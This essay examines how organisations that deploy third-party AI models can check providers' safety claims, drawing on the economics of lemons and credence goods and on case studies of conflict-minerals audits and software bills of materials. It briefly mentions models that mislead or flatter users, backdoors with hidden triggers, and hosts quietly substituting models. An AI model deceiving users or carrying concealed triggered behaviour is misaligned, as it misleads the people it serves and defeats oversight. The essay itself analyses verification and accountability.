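# Can Companies That Deploy AI Models Verify the Safety Claims of the Companies That Build Them?

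## What a deployer needs to know about a model it did not build

Few organisations that use advanced AI train it themselves. A bank, hospital or software firm usually pays for access to a model that another company has trained, builds a product or internal tool around it, and is responsible to its own customers for the output. The upstream provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Most of what the deployer knows about the model's safety comes from the provider, through a system card (a published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards), technical documentation, answers to a purchasing questionnaire and perhaps some contract clauses.

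These statements may well be true, but a deployer usually cannot tell just by reading them. How much it can verify by other means depends on what each claim is about and who holds the evidence.

### An insurer and its suppliers

Suppose an insurer builds an agent to handle claims. The agent uses a language model to read a policyholder's letter, look up the policy, ask for missing documents and draft a decision for an employee to approve. The insurer did not train the model and accesses it over the internet. EU law would call the insurer a "downstream provider" for building the agent and a "deployer" for using it.

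The company is invented, but its position is common. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, mostly in trials, and respondents said they rely heavily on outside suppliers. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that for core work insurers prefer to build their own applications on existing third-party or open-source models. Agents made up only 84 of the 957 uses the survey identified, but chatbots that give information about claims are already in production, and insurers expect wider use in claims work within three to five years.

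Suppose a policyholder writes to an insurer about a burst pipe. The insurer's software combines the letter with its own instructions and the relevant pages of the policy, then sends everything to the model's provider. The provider routes the request, may screen it with filters called safety classifiers, and may add more instructions. The model's weights, which are numbers set by training, determine the likely candidates for each piece of the answer, and a sampling rule picks one. The insurer gets back the text of the answer and the name of a model.

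The provider controls nearly everything between the letter and the text. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing services that sell coding agents, lists the weights, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, any added prompts and context, and the numerical format in which the computer stores and multiplies the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that a provider can change much of this without changing the model's public name. It adds that outsiders can't inspect the provider's system prompts (the standing instructions it adds) or see how it routes requests. The insurer has black-box access, which means it can only send inputs and read outputs. It does control its own instructions and documents, the tools the agent may use, and how much its staff review.

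Other companies may come between the insurer and the model's developer. A cloud host may sell access to the model under its own contract, and the insurer then depends on two firms to deliver what the system card describes. For instance, AWS's *Available models* promises customers of one Amazon service the same Claude models, under the same names, that the developer, Anthropic, sells directly. The insurer may instead buy a finished system from a specialist. In September 2026, CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). The buyer of a finished system may not even see the prompts that go to the model.

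The provider also lacks knowledge, since it does not see the insurer's procedures or learn which policyholders got a wrong decision. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a policy analysis by the US government agency NTIA, credits developers with "privileged knowledge" of their models but notes that the context and mode of deployment shape the actual effects, and it calls for information to flow both ways. Either side can cause harm because of what it does not know. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that a firm that modifies someone else's model may be unable to find the risks it has introduced if it lacks access to the original or information about it. For example, an insurer that retrained the model on old claims files could weaken a safeguard it did not know existed.

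### Lemons and credence goods

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about the quality of a product than the buyer can find out. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using second-hand cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is sound or a lemon (a bad car). Buyers cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of sound cars, so they don't sell, and lemons make up a growing share of the cars on sale.

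In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But if only the owners know each car's quality, then at a price of 1 only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to buyers, who therefore won't pay 1. In general, at price p the cars for sale have average quality p/2 and are worth 3p/4 to buyers, so nobody trades at any price. If neither side can tell the cars apart, trade resumes, which shows that the harm comes from the difference in knowledge and not from ignorance itself.

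AI providers do not fully understand their own models. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes both an information asymmetry between providers and the investors, insurers and purchasers who deal with them, and an uncertainty that all of them share. Perhaps nobody knows how a model will treat a very unusual flood claim, but the provider knows how many tests it ran and which results it left out of the system card. This asymmetry, rather than the shared uncertainty, can produce a market for lemons.

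The market for AI models still functions because buyers can see some qualities, such as how well a model reads a letter, and they trade on those. Akerlof's argument applies to the qualities they can't see. A provider that spends an extra month on safety tests will struggle to charge for it if a careless rival can publish the same claims in its own system card. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract the problem, but the first two work only where the buyer eventually notices a bad purchase. Labels have a similar weakness, since someone has to make them reliable. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulated a market in which consumers choose among AI systems of hidden quality, and concluded that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that the low-accuracy labels reliably identify the bad systems.

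Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying and learn what a wine is like by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence goods for those whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that the term now covers two different situations. In the first, a motorist can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed so large a repair. In the second, a shopper cannot tell whether tuna came from "dolphin-friendly" boats, because the fish tastes the same. Many AI safety claims resemble the tuna example. The insurer could settle insurance claims for years without seeing anything that distinguishes a thoroughly tested model from a barely tested one.

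Dulleck and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 936 participants to find out what makes trade in credence goods work. They varied four conditions: liability (the seller must supply a quality that meets the buyer's need), verifiability (the buyer can see which quality arrived, and the seller must charge accordingly), reputation and competition. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough. In the experiment, liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. Reputation did little, and competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient without liability.

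Checking suppliers may still be useful, because the experiment modelled the repair shop rather than the tuna, and its verifiability condition only stopped sellers from charging for more than they delivered. They could still deliver too little. The result does suggest that finding a problem helps a buyer less when the seller faces no consequences. Indemnity clauses and other contract terms are meant to create those consequences.

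### Attestation and verification

An attestation is a supplier's signed or published claim, given without the means to check it. Verification is a check that could show the claim to be false, using evidence the supplier does not fully control.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with everyday advice that passes this test. The advice is to ask for the old part back when a mechanic proposes to replace it. A mechanic who replaced nothing may have no old part to hand over. The check is imperfect because a dishonest mechanic could keep worn parts to give to such customers, which would put the evidence back under the supplier's control. A customer who had marked the original part with paint would be safer.

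Suppose the insurer's purchasing department sends the provider a questionnaire asking whether it tests its models for misleading answers, and the provider ticks yes. A provider that runs no such tests could also tick yes, and the insurer could not tell from the form. Adding more questions would only produce more unverified attestations. If the insurer's duty is simply to have the form on file, the result is paper compliance, meaning that the document exists whether or not it is accurate or changes anything.

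Some insurers also collect their own evidence. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), a summary by lawyers of EIOPA's findings, describes firms that log prompts and outputs and run consistency checks. It notes that a firm can compare output with input even if it cannot see inside the model. If the provider has promised that the model quotes policy wording faithfully, a log full of misquotations is independent evidence against that promise.

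Attestations are useful because a false one can seriously harm the signer if it comes to light. In computer security, the word also means a signed record that software can check automatically. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses this second sense in describing a gate that validates a model's signatures and records of origin, then admits, quarantines or blocks the file. Such a gate can detect a tampered file, but whether it can detect a false statement by the signer again depends on where the evidence comes from.

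### Four kinds of safety claim

What it takes to expose a false claim depends on what the claim is about. Safety claims fall into four kinds, and the insurer's provider makes one of each. The wording is invented, but real providers publish similar statements.

| Kind | General form | What the insurer's provider states |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model that answers is the one the provider tested | "This model name always refers to the fixed version described in our system card." |
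| Behaviour | The model does harmful thing X no more often than rate Y | "In simulated customer conversations, the model misled the user in fewer than 1 in 200." |
| Process | The provider carried out its tests and safeguards as described | "Before release we ran 4,000 simulated conversations and had each one reviewed." |
| Organisation | The company protects the weights, reports incidents and keeps its commitments | "We notify customers of any serious safety incident within 72 hours." |

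A provider's claim about which model it is serving can cover less than it seems to. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID refers to one snapshot, a fixed version whose weights and configuration it does not update. The page also says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, and that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A provider could therefore keep this promise while changing other parts of the system that answers the insurer. The insurer's main evidence that the promise holds is a model name that the provider itself sends back.

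The behaviour claim is the one an insurer can test best. It can run old claims files through the agent and compare the results with the outcomes it knows to be correct. But it cannot repeat the provider's measurement without the provider's conversations, and a rate of 1 in 200 in simulated chats may be quite different for letters about burst pipes.

A process claim is about events inside the provider's company. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying to users and flattering them. A customer cannot tell from the model's answers how many sessions Anthropic ran, because the answers would look the same if it had run 400.

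Organisation claims often concern future conduct, such as whether the provider will report incidents. If the insurer receives no incident notice for a year, it cannot tell whether there were no incidents or the provider kept quiet about them. It may learn the truth from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee, but it is unlikely to learn it from the model.

The claims also depend on each other. The figure of 1 in 200 applies to the insurer's model only if the identity claim is true, and it is credible only if the provider ran and reviewed the conversations. A deployer that can test behaviour itself relies less on the provider's claims, but only for the behaviours it thinks to test and on the days it tests them.

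### If the deployer can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and the insurer could run such a model on its own machines. It could then compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the developer's. After that, nobody outside the insurer can swap or update the model unnoticed. The insurer also gains white-box access, so it can inspect the weights and the model's internal computations. *CertClaim* uses this difference between open-weight and closed models when it calibrates an audit of a hosted service. The auditor can compare the service with the public file if the model is open-weight, but only with the developer's own service if the model is closed. A developer that is audited as the seller of its own closed model therefore supplies both the service under audit and the standard for judging it.

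A matching hash proves that the insurer holds the published file, but it connects that file to the safety tests only if the system card records the hash of the version the developer tested. The weights contain no incident log or count of test conversations. Inspection also has limits. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* classes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, as a serious risk that is difficult to verify. Classifiers and other safeguards that run beside the model may not come with the download, so the insurer may have to supply its own.

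If the insurer rents the open-weight model from a host instead of running it, the insurer loses even the ability to confirm which model it is using. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the customer cannot know whether the host serves the model it names or a modified version, a substitute or a distilled model (one trained to imitate another).

### Older attempts to check distant suppliers

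Buyers in other industries have struggled with suppliers they cannot see for longer than deployers of AI have. Manufacturers have had to ask which mines produced the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products, though layers of traders and smelters separate them from those mines. Software buyers have begun to demand lists of the components in the programs they install. A buyer cannot tell by looking at a mineral whether it came from a mine that funds an armed group, but can, at least in principle, check a component list against the software. Both efforts have run long enough for researchers to measure their results, but the rules on documenting AI models have not.

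## Conflict minerals reporting: supplier surveys, smelter audits and mine tags

Most tantalum goes into capacitors, small parts that store energy in phones, laptops and cars. The east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is one of the world's main sources of coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, and miners there dig much of it by hand. The coltan passes from the miners to local traders, then to an exporter, and often through an international trading firm before it reaches a smelter, which extracts the metal. The smelter sells the tantalum to a capacitor maker, a board maker puts the capacitors into circuit boards, and a laptop company buys the boards. The laptop company may never have dealt with anyone earlier in the chain than the board maker.

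Armed groups in the region charge miners for access to the mines, tax the ore and put up roadblocks. Inspecting a finished capacitor can't show whether its materials funded these groups, and in July 2010 the US Congress tried to make the companies that use such parts find out. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation, requires companies to disclose their use of tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from the DRC and its neighbours. Congress expected this to reduce the armed groups' income and so pressure them to stop fighting.

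### What the rule requires

The Act left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and companies first filed under it in 2014. Congress also told its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to report on whether the rule worked. The last of those reports, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), describes the process in three steps:

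1. The company works out whether any product it makes, or pays others to make, needs one of the four metals.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to learn whether the metals may have come from the DRC or one of nine adjoining countries, and whether they came from scrap.
3. If they may have come from those countries and may not be scrap, it carries out due diligence. This means following a recognised framework to trace the metals' source and chain of custody, and to find out whether armed groups benefited.

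The company files a short form with the SEC and, where the third step applies, a longer conflict minerals report. It can keep buying whatever it likes, because it is only required to inquire and publish what it finds.

The SEC did not prescribe a method for the country-of-origin inquiry. A company can use reasonably reliable statements about which plants processed its metals and where the ore came from. According to the text accompanying the rule, the company has reason to believe such a statement if a recognised industry group has designated the plant "conflict-free" after an independent audit. A company could therefore meet the inquiry requirement with statements from its suppliers, backed by somebody else's audit of the plant.

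The rule also provides for an independent audit of the company's report. The auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company designed its due diligence to fit the framework and whether the report matches what the company did. Because the audit tests only claims about process, a company could survey every supplier, receive useless answers and still pass if it described all of this accurately.

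Few companies now need even this audit. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule, but held that making companies declare that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their right to free speech. SEC staff then issued guidance that companies did not have to label their products, and needed an audit only if they chose to call one "DRC conflict free".

In April 2017 the staff went further and announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that reported only on their country-of-origin inquiry and left out due diligence. The law firm Skadden confirmed in *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) that this policy remained in effect. The policy does not bind the commission, which could still act against a company that skips due diligence.

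GAO searched all 1,017 filings from 2023 and found seven that included an audit. Another 114 companies said that, in line with the SEC's guidance, they had not filed one. In 2016, GAO had recommended that the Commerce Department assess the accuracy of these audits and set standards for them, but by February 2023 the department had done neither.

Even the remaining duty may not last. In March 2026 a House committee sent a repeal bill, *119 HR 7085 RH* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the full chamber. In June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements. They cited a 2015 press estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and argued that the filings still gave no reliable information about whether the minerals financed armed groups.

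### What companies reported in 2023

The filings largely support that last complaint. GAO read a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings, so its estimates for all companies have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. It found that 97% of companies had made a country-of-origin inquiry. At that stage, 47% concluded that their minerals might have come from the covered countries, 15% concluded that they had not, and 33% could not tell.

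An estimated 94% went on to due diligence, although the SEC's staff had said they could skip it. One person in the industry told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and the fear of losing business. Of the companies that did due diligence, 62% still could not determine whether their minerals came from the covered countries. Another 33% concluded that the minerals may have come from there, and no company ruled that out.

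Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence, about 14 in this sample, could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said no. They may all have had clean supply chains, but the published filings would look much the same if companies that found a link to an armed group had dropped the supplier before filing or reported that they could not reach a conclusion.

Companies usually say they could not determine where their minerals came from. This is hard to prove false, because a reader would need evidence of what the company knew. It may also be honest, since the Commerce Department could not determine which smelters' minerals had financed armed groups, according to leaders of the House Financial Services Committee.

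### Supplier surveys

Companies use three tools to trace their metals, and each covers a different part of the supply chain. Surveys trace metals from the finished product back to the smelter. A laptop company asks its suppliers which smelters processed their metals, the suppliers ask their own suppliers, and the answers come back up the chain. An estimated 95% of companies sent surveys to their suppliers, and nearly all of these used the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a questionnaire from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry initiative on sourcing.

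People in the industry told GAO that supplier surveys go wrong for several reasons. A company may work with about 1,000 suppliers, and some electronic components move back and forth between two or three factories before they go further, which makes them hard to trace. Some distributors don't answer because they did not manufacture anything. Among the companies that ran a survey, 42% reported that some suppliers did not reply, and 43% of all companies named incomplete or inaccurate answers as a problem.

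Even a complete survey response may be of little use, because some suppliers list the smelters behind everything they sell, not just the parts the customer bought. If a capacitor maker lists 30 smelters, a laptop company cannot tell which of them processed the tantalum in the capacitors it bought. Two-thirds of companies complained about this lack of product-level information or about the complexity of their supply chains.

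Still, the buyer can check the smelter names in a survey answer. The Commerce Department published a list of all known processing plants in 2014, and audit programmes publish lists of the plants that meet their standards. A buyer can use these lists to catch a supplier that names an unlisted plant, but is much less likely to catch one that leaves a plant out of its answer.

### Smelter audits

Relatively few plants turn ore into metal, though there may be thousands of mines supplying them and thousands of products containing the metal. GAO therefore described smelters and refiners as a "choke point". One good audit of a smelter could serve every company that uses its metal. Audits of AI developers could come to serve many companies in the same way, since many deployers depend on a few providers.

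The best-known programme is RMI's Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP). Independent assessors examine smelters' management and sourcing practices, and RMI lists those that conform. An estimated 79% of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from RMAP or a similar programme.

Smelters take part in audits because their customers ask them to. Some have withdrawn, arguing that the SEC rule does not apply to many of their direct customers. Those that stay regard the origin of their ore as a trade secret. According to people GAO interviewed, some programmes therefore tell downstream companies only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk countries, while others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. Buyers learn that a smelter passed but cannot see the evidence, so they depend on the auditor to catch false claims about where the ore came from.

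### Tags at the mine

The smelter has a similar problem with its own suppliers, and tags are meant to solve it. Inspectors first confirm that a mine is free of armed groups. Agents at the mine then bag the ore and attach numbered tags, and a record of the numbers follows each bag to the point of export.

Tracking a mine tag shows where the tag has been, but it shows where the ore came from only if nobody can put other ore in the bag or obtain spare tags. Some in the industry have proposed blockchain as a remedy. A blockchain protects a record after someone has entered it but cannot correct a false first entry. It could not correct a false label in an AI supply chain either.

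Validating the mines is also difficult. A DRC official estimated that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four metals, many of them remote and some dangerous to visit. Inspectors reached only about two-thirds of the small-scale sites between 2017 and 2021, although a mine with the best rating needs a new inspection every year. Tags cover little of the gold trade, because gold is valuable, easy to carry and easy to melt down with gold from elsewhere. Smugglers take most of the DRC's hand-mined gold out through neighbouring countries.

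Tags have also failed for the other metals. The UN Group of Experts, which monitors the conflict for the Security Council, found that smugglers used tagging schemes' paperwork to bring illicit minerals into the official trade. In December 2023 the group reported that due diligence for tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province.

### How coltan from Rubaya became Rwandan

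The mines near the town of Rubaya, in North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. ITSCI, a tagging scheme that tin and tantalum industry bodies set up, stopped tagging there in December 2023 as armed groups moved in. By April 2024 M23, a rebel group that Rwanda's army supports, had captured the mines. UN experts estimate that M23 has since earned $800,000 a month from the coltan. They also estimate that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of it a month into Rwanda between May and October 2024, which they called the region's "largest contamination of mineral supply chains" in a decade.

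The campaign group Global Witness spent a year investigating where the ore went next. Four traders who sold smuggled Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told its researchers that the coltan received ITSCI tags (*Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?*, 2026). One smuggler said exporters from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, attached the tags themselves, although only Rwandan officials may do so. Another said he could call the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed.

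Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought ore from Rubaya. Several exporters did not reply to its questions, and most of the traders and smelters that did reply denied buying conflict coltan. Much of the evidence against particular exporters comes from unnamed traders, but the UN experts had separately named one of the five as a buyer of Rubaya coltan in July 2025. Rwanda's official coltan exports had also grown to more than 2.5 times their 2021 level by 2025, which is hard to explain by local mining alone.

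The smelter audits did not stop the trade. Global Witness identified eight smelters, six of them in China, that processed most of the coltan exported from Rwanda. All eight passed RMAP assessments in 2024 and 2025, and seven of those assessments covered part of the period when M23 held the mines. Global Witness found that at least four of the eight had probably processed coltan linked to the conflict. The audit reports for two of the eight indicate no purchases from high-risk areas, but trade data show that both received coltan from Rwanda during the period under review.

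Global Witness' explanation for this failure is persuasive. An auditor is supposed to check whether a mine could plausibly have produced the ore the smelter bought. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and its owner sells 8 tonnes a month to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees 8 tonnes from a mine with a capacity of 10 and finds nothing wrong. Only someone who saw all three sets of books would notice that the mine was selling 24 tonnes a month. Smelters and their auditors usually do not know who else buys from the same mine, or how much.

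Companies further down the chain still rely on these audits. When Global Witness asked Samsung about its purchases from Ningxia Orient Tantalum Industry, one of the four smelters, Samsung replied that it had reviewed the matter and had no concerns, and referred to the smelter's RMI audit. The smelter denies processing conflict coltan. The EU recognised RMAP in 2025 under its conflict minerals law, so importers can use the programme to show that they have met their duties.

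### The replies from RMI and ITSCI

RMI rejected as unfounded the claim that its audits cannot ensure smelters are conflict-free. It pointed out that ore can stay in storage for months, in at least one case more than 12, so an audit in 2026 might be the first to cover a shipment from 2024. It also objected that many of Global Witness' data points predated the recent escalation of the war. The storage delay could explain why an auditor missed a particular shipment, but auditors who cannot add up a mine's total sales would still miss smuggled ore when it arrived.

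In its published reply to the investigation, ITSCI accused Global Witness of repeating old allegations and of naming companies without linking any specific shipment to the financing of armed groups. It denied that Rwandan officials have unlimited tags, saying it hands them out every two weeks in amounts that match each mine's plausible output. It said it had suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named and opened serious incident reports on three more. It also said it had recorded 184 incidents involving implausible quantities or misuse of tags in 2025, 44 of them at the highest level of risk, compared with the 70 that Global Witness counted.

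The missing shipments weaken Global Witness' case, though outsiders could hardly have done better. The group had asked ITSCI for production figures by mine and records of individual sales, but ITSCI declined, citing confidentiality. ITSCI argues that the OECD guidance on mineral supply chains, which nearly all companies use, protects such commercial information. Without that information, an outsider can neither prove nor disprove that a given bag came from Rubaya.

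ITSCI also rejected the idea that its tags certify anything. It describes itself as a provider of information that companies use in their own due diligence, and it stresses that they remain responsible for what they buy. It made the same point about smelter audits, quoting RMAP's standard for tin and tantalum, which disclaims any finding that "material at the auditee is conflict-free". So a smelter can pass its audit, and a bag can carry a genuine tag, without anyone having certified that the ore is conflict-free. Samsung, however, treated the audit in its answer as a reason to have no concerns about the smelter, and the SEC assumed in its 2012 text that audits would produce a "conflict-free" designation.

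Suspension, ITSCI's main sanction, works only if an exporter cannot switch to another scheme. Three suspended exporters turned to a competitor, Better Mining, which does not publish its members or the risks it finds. Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan, and told Global Witness that it had not yet decided whether to accept one of the three, Sunrise Metal Company. When Sunrise stopped exporting after its suspension in April 2025, a new firm with the same address in its corporate documents began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. The new firm started working with Better Mining in the same month.

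### Effects on tracing and on violence

Companies know more than they did when the rule began. GAO estimates that 63% reached at least a preliminary conclusion about their minerals' origin in 2023, up from 49% in 2015. Schemes to trace tin, tantalum and tungsten have spread to more mines and have uncovered problems. One organisation that supports tracing in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 of them as highly serious. Large buyers have sometimes acted on what they learned, and one company reported removing every smelter that did not meet RMAP's standards from its supply chain.

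There is also some evidence of benefits at the mines. The State Department reported in 2017 that tracing and due diligence had led to reforms that reduced the presence of armed groups around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A 2020 report comparing mining communities found that households in areas with tracing schemes suffered less interference from undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel safer. The best evidence about the filings themselves is a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues. According to GAO's summary, once companies began to file in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten sites, but more likely in territories with an average number of gold sites.

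GAO's own analysis, however, showed no decrease in violence. It used a database of violent events in eastern DRC from July 2004 to December 2022 to compare the territories that the rule was likely to affect most with the others, before and after July 2010. The model controlled for fixed differences between territories, events that affected all of them in the same month, and factors such as mineral prices and rainfall. In the affected territories with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month rose by between 43% and 95% of its earlier level. GAO also found that the rule had probably made no difference in the neighbouring countries, which it compared separately with similar poor countries elsewhere.

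Earlier studies suggest why violence might have moved to the gold mines. Most of the DRC's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule does not cover, and gold is harder to trace than the other metals. Armed groups that wanted to keep their income therefore had reason to fight over gold. If that is right, tracing affected the other metals, and part of its effect was to push armed groups towards gold.

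The SEC objected that GAO had blamed the rule for effects of the Act, drawn causal conclusions that its methods did not support, cited studies selectively and said too little about the limits of the violence data. GAO adjusted its model, ran further tests and reported that its results barely changed. The SEC's first objection still has some merit. GAO's analysis starts two years before the rule existed, because companies and governments reacted to the Act as soon as it passed. The territories it treats as most affected include those where the DRC's president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011. Some of the harm may therefore come from the ban, or from buyers who left the region early, rather than from companies' later disclosures.

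GAO's experts did not expect a disclosure rule to bring peace on its own, because armed groups also fund themselves through roadblocks, looting and kidnapping. The violence figures are therefore poor evidence of whether the filings were accurate.

### Claims that a buyer could have tested

The laptop company had more ways to catch a false claim than its filing suggests, but most did not involve the survey, the audit or the tag. For example, it could check a smelter's claim to avoid high-risk countries against customs records. Total trade figures can also show how much ore a tagging scheme misses. According to ITSCI, other countries imported 3,264 tonnes of Rwandan tantalum ore in 2025, while its scheme traced 2,038 tonnes of exports. ITSCI cites the gap to show that it does not dominate the market, but a buyer could also read it as a warning that more than a third of the trade had no ITSCI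 tag.

The ore itself can also provide evidence of its origin. Rwandan coltan typically contains much less tantalum than coltan from Rubaya, and Global Witness saw a laboratory result for a Rwandan export sample with a tantalum grade above 41%. Germany paid for a more precise test, which identifies a mineral's origin from its chemical composition. Rwanda questioned the test's reliability and refused to allow it, so nobody has used it for its intended purpose. Some trading companies cited their own mineral analyses when they denied buying from Rubaya. Such an analysis counts as verification only if the buyer, or someone independent of the seller, took the sample.

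The list of smelters was the most useful part of many filings for outsiders, who could compare it with trade data. Global Witness used such lists to connect the Rubaya mines with Microsoft, Sony, Toyota and other brands. Apple and several other companies stopped including the list in 2024.

The laptop company could not have learned from any of this whether its own capacitors contained tantalum from Rubaya. A buyer can test ore for its origin before it reaches the smelter, but smelting destroys the evidence, and the laptop company buys only finished parts.

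## Software bills of materials: component lists and signed attestations

A finished program usually still contains the parts that went into it, unlike smelted metal, which retains no evidence of where its ore came from. Developers usually build software on packages that other people have published, and those packages rely on further packages. Programmers call all of these dependencies. A dependency is direct if the developer chose it, and transitive if it came along with another package. *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java* (Balliu, Baudry and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 open-source Java projects, which had from 3 to 749 dependencies each.

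A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components. The supplier usually generates it with a tool and passes it on as a file in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. A buyer can load the lists for all its software into one database and compare them with public records of security flaws.

Suppose the insurer from the first section bought its customer portal from a software firm and runs it on its own servers. In simplified form, one entry in the portal's SBOM might look like this:

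| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | log4j-core |
| Producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 |
| Hash | A code computed from the component's file |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Relationship | Required by the portal's search module |

The entry lists the component as part of the portal and gives its version number. It doesn't indicate whether the component is safe, but the insurer can look up the name and version.

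### Looking for Log4j

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to record their own activity. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a serious flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project. An attacker who could get a program to record a specially written line of text could take control of the machine. The flaw became public in December, before a fix was generally available. Thousands of packages contained Log4j, often through a chain of other packages, and Apache had no list of who used it.

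With a complete set of SBOMs, the insurer could have searched its database for log4j-core and found that the portal used version 2.14.1. That version was older than 2.15.0, Apache's first fix, so the insurer could have asked the supplier for an upgrade the same day.

Hardly anyone seems to have used a software bill of materials (SBOM) to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed the incident with help from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and published its findings in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported finding vulnerable copies that way.

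The organisations that coped best already had good inventories of the software on their systems and staff ready to act on that information. Israel's cyber directorate, for example, combined vulnerability scans with a database of system configurations and data from internet providers. Many others depended on their vendors to tell them whether a product was affected. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a long list of vulnerable products, so that buyers who did not know a product's components could search by product. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

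Log4j is a good argument for SBOMs but poor evidence that they work. SBOMs had entered federal purchasing policy only in May 2021, through an executive order. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), which records a meeting with 12 people from six agencies, says federal staff recalled that no tools for SBOMs existed that year. The Cyber Safety Review Board said missing version numbers and inconsistent fields made the lists hard to search automatically, and it recommended better tools.

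### The component list and the Common Form

A component list would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers inserted malicious code into the supplier's own product and customers installed it in a routine update. To reduce that risk, a buyer needs to know how the supplier protects its development process. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, led to separate measures on components and on development practices.

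Accounts of US policy often conflate SBOMs with signed attestations. In September 2022, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-22-18, which required every federal agency to obtain a statement from its software suppliers that they followed official guidance on secure development. Each agency could decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts. Hamer and colleagues say the 2021 order obliged every federal supplier to issue a complete SBOM, but the agency staff at their meeting agreed that the White House did not yet directly require one.

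In March 2024, OMB and CISA released a standard form for the supplier's statement, the Secure Software Development Attestation Form, or "Common Form". Chief executives used it to attest, to the best of their ability, that their companies followed practices drawn from a framework by NIST, the US standards institute. If a supplier could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product.

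The Common Form contained claims about how software was developed, which an agency could not check by examining the software. Even an accurate form would have given an agency little information about the product itself, and staff at the 2025 meeting compared this to a clean kitchen that can still produce dangerous food. A second Biden order, in January 2025, would have replaced the form with technical, machine-readable attestations that tracked where software came from. President Trump withdrew that plan in June 2025 but left the Common Form in force.

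The requirements lasted until January 23, 2026, when OMB's director rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memo. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), known as M-26-05, called them "unproven and burdensome" and said they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said they had kept agencies from designing their own checks and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software. They may still use the Common Form, and they may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request.

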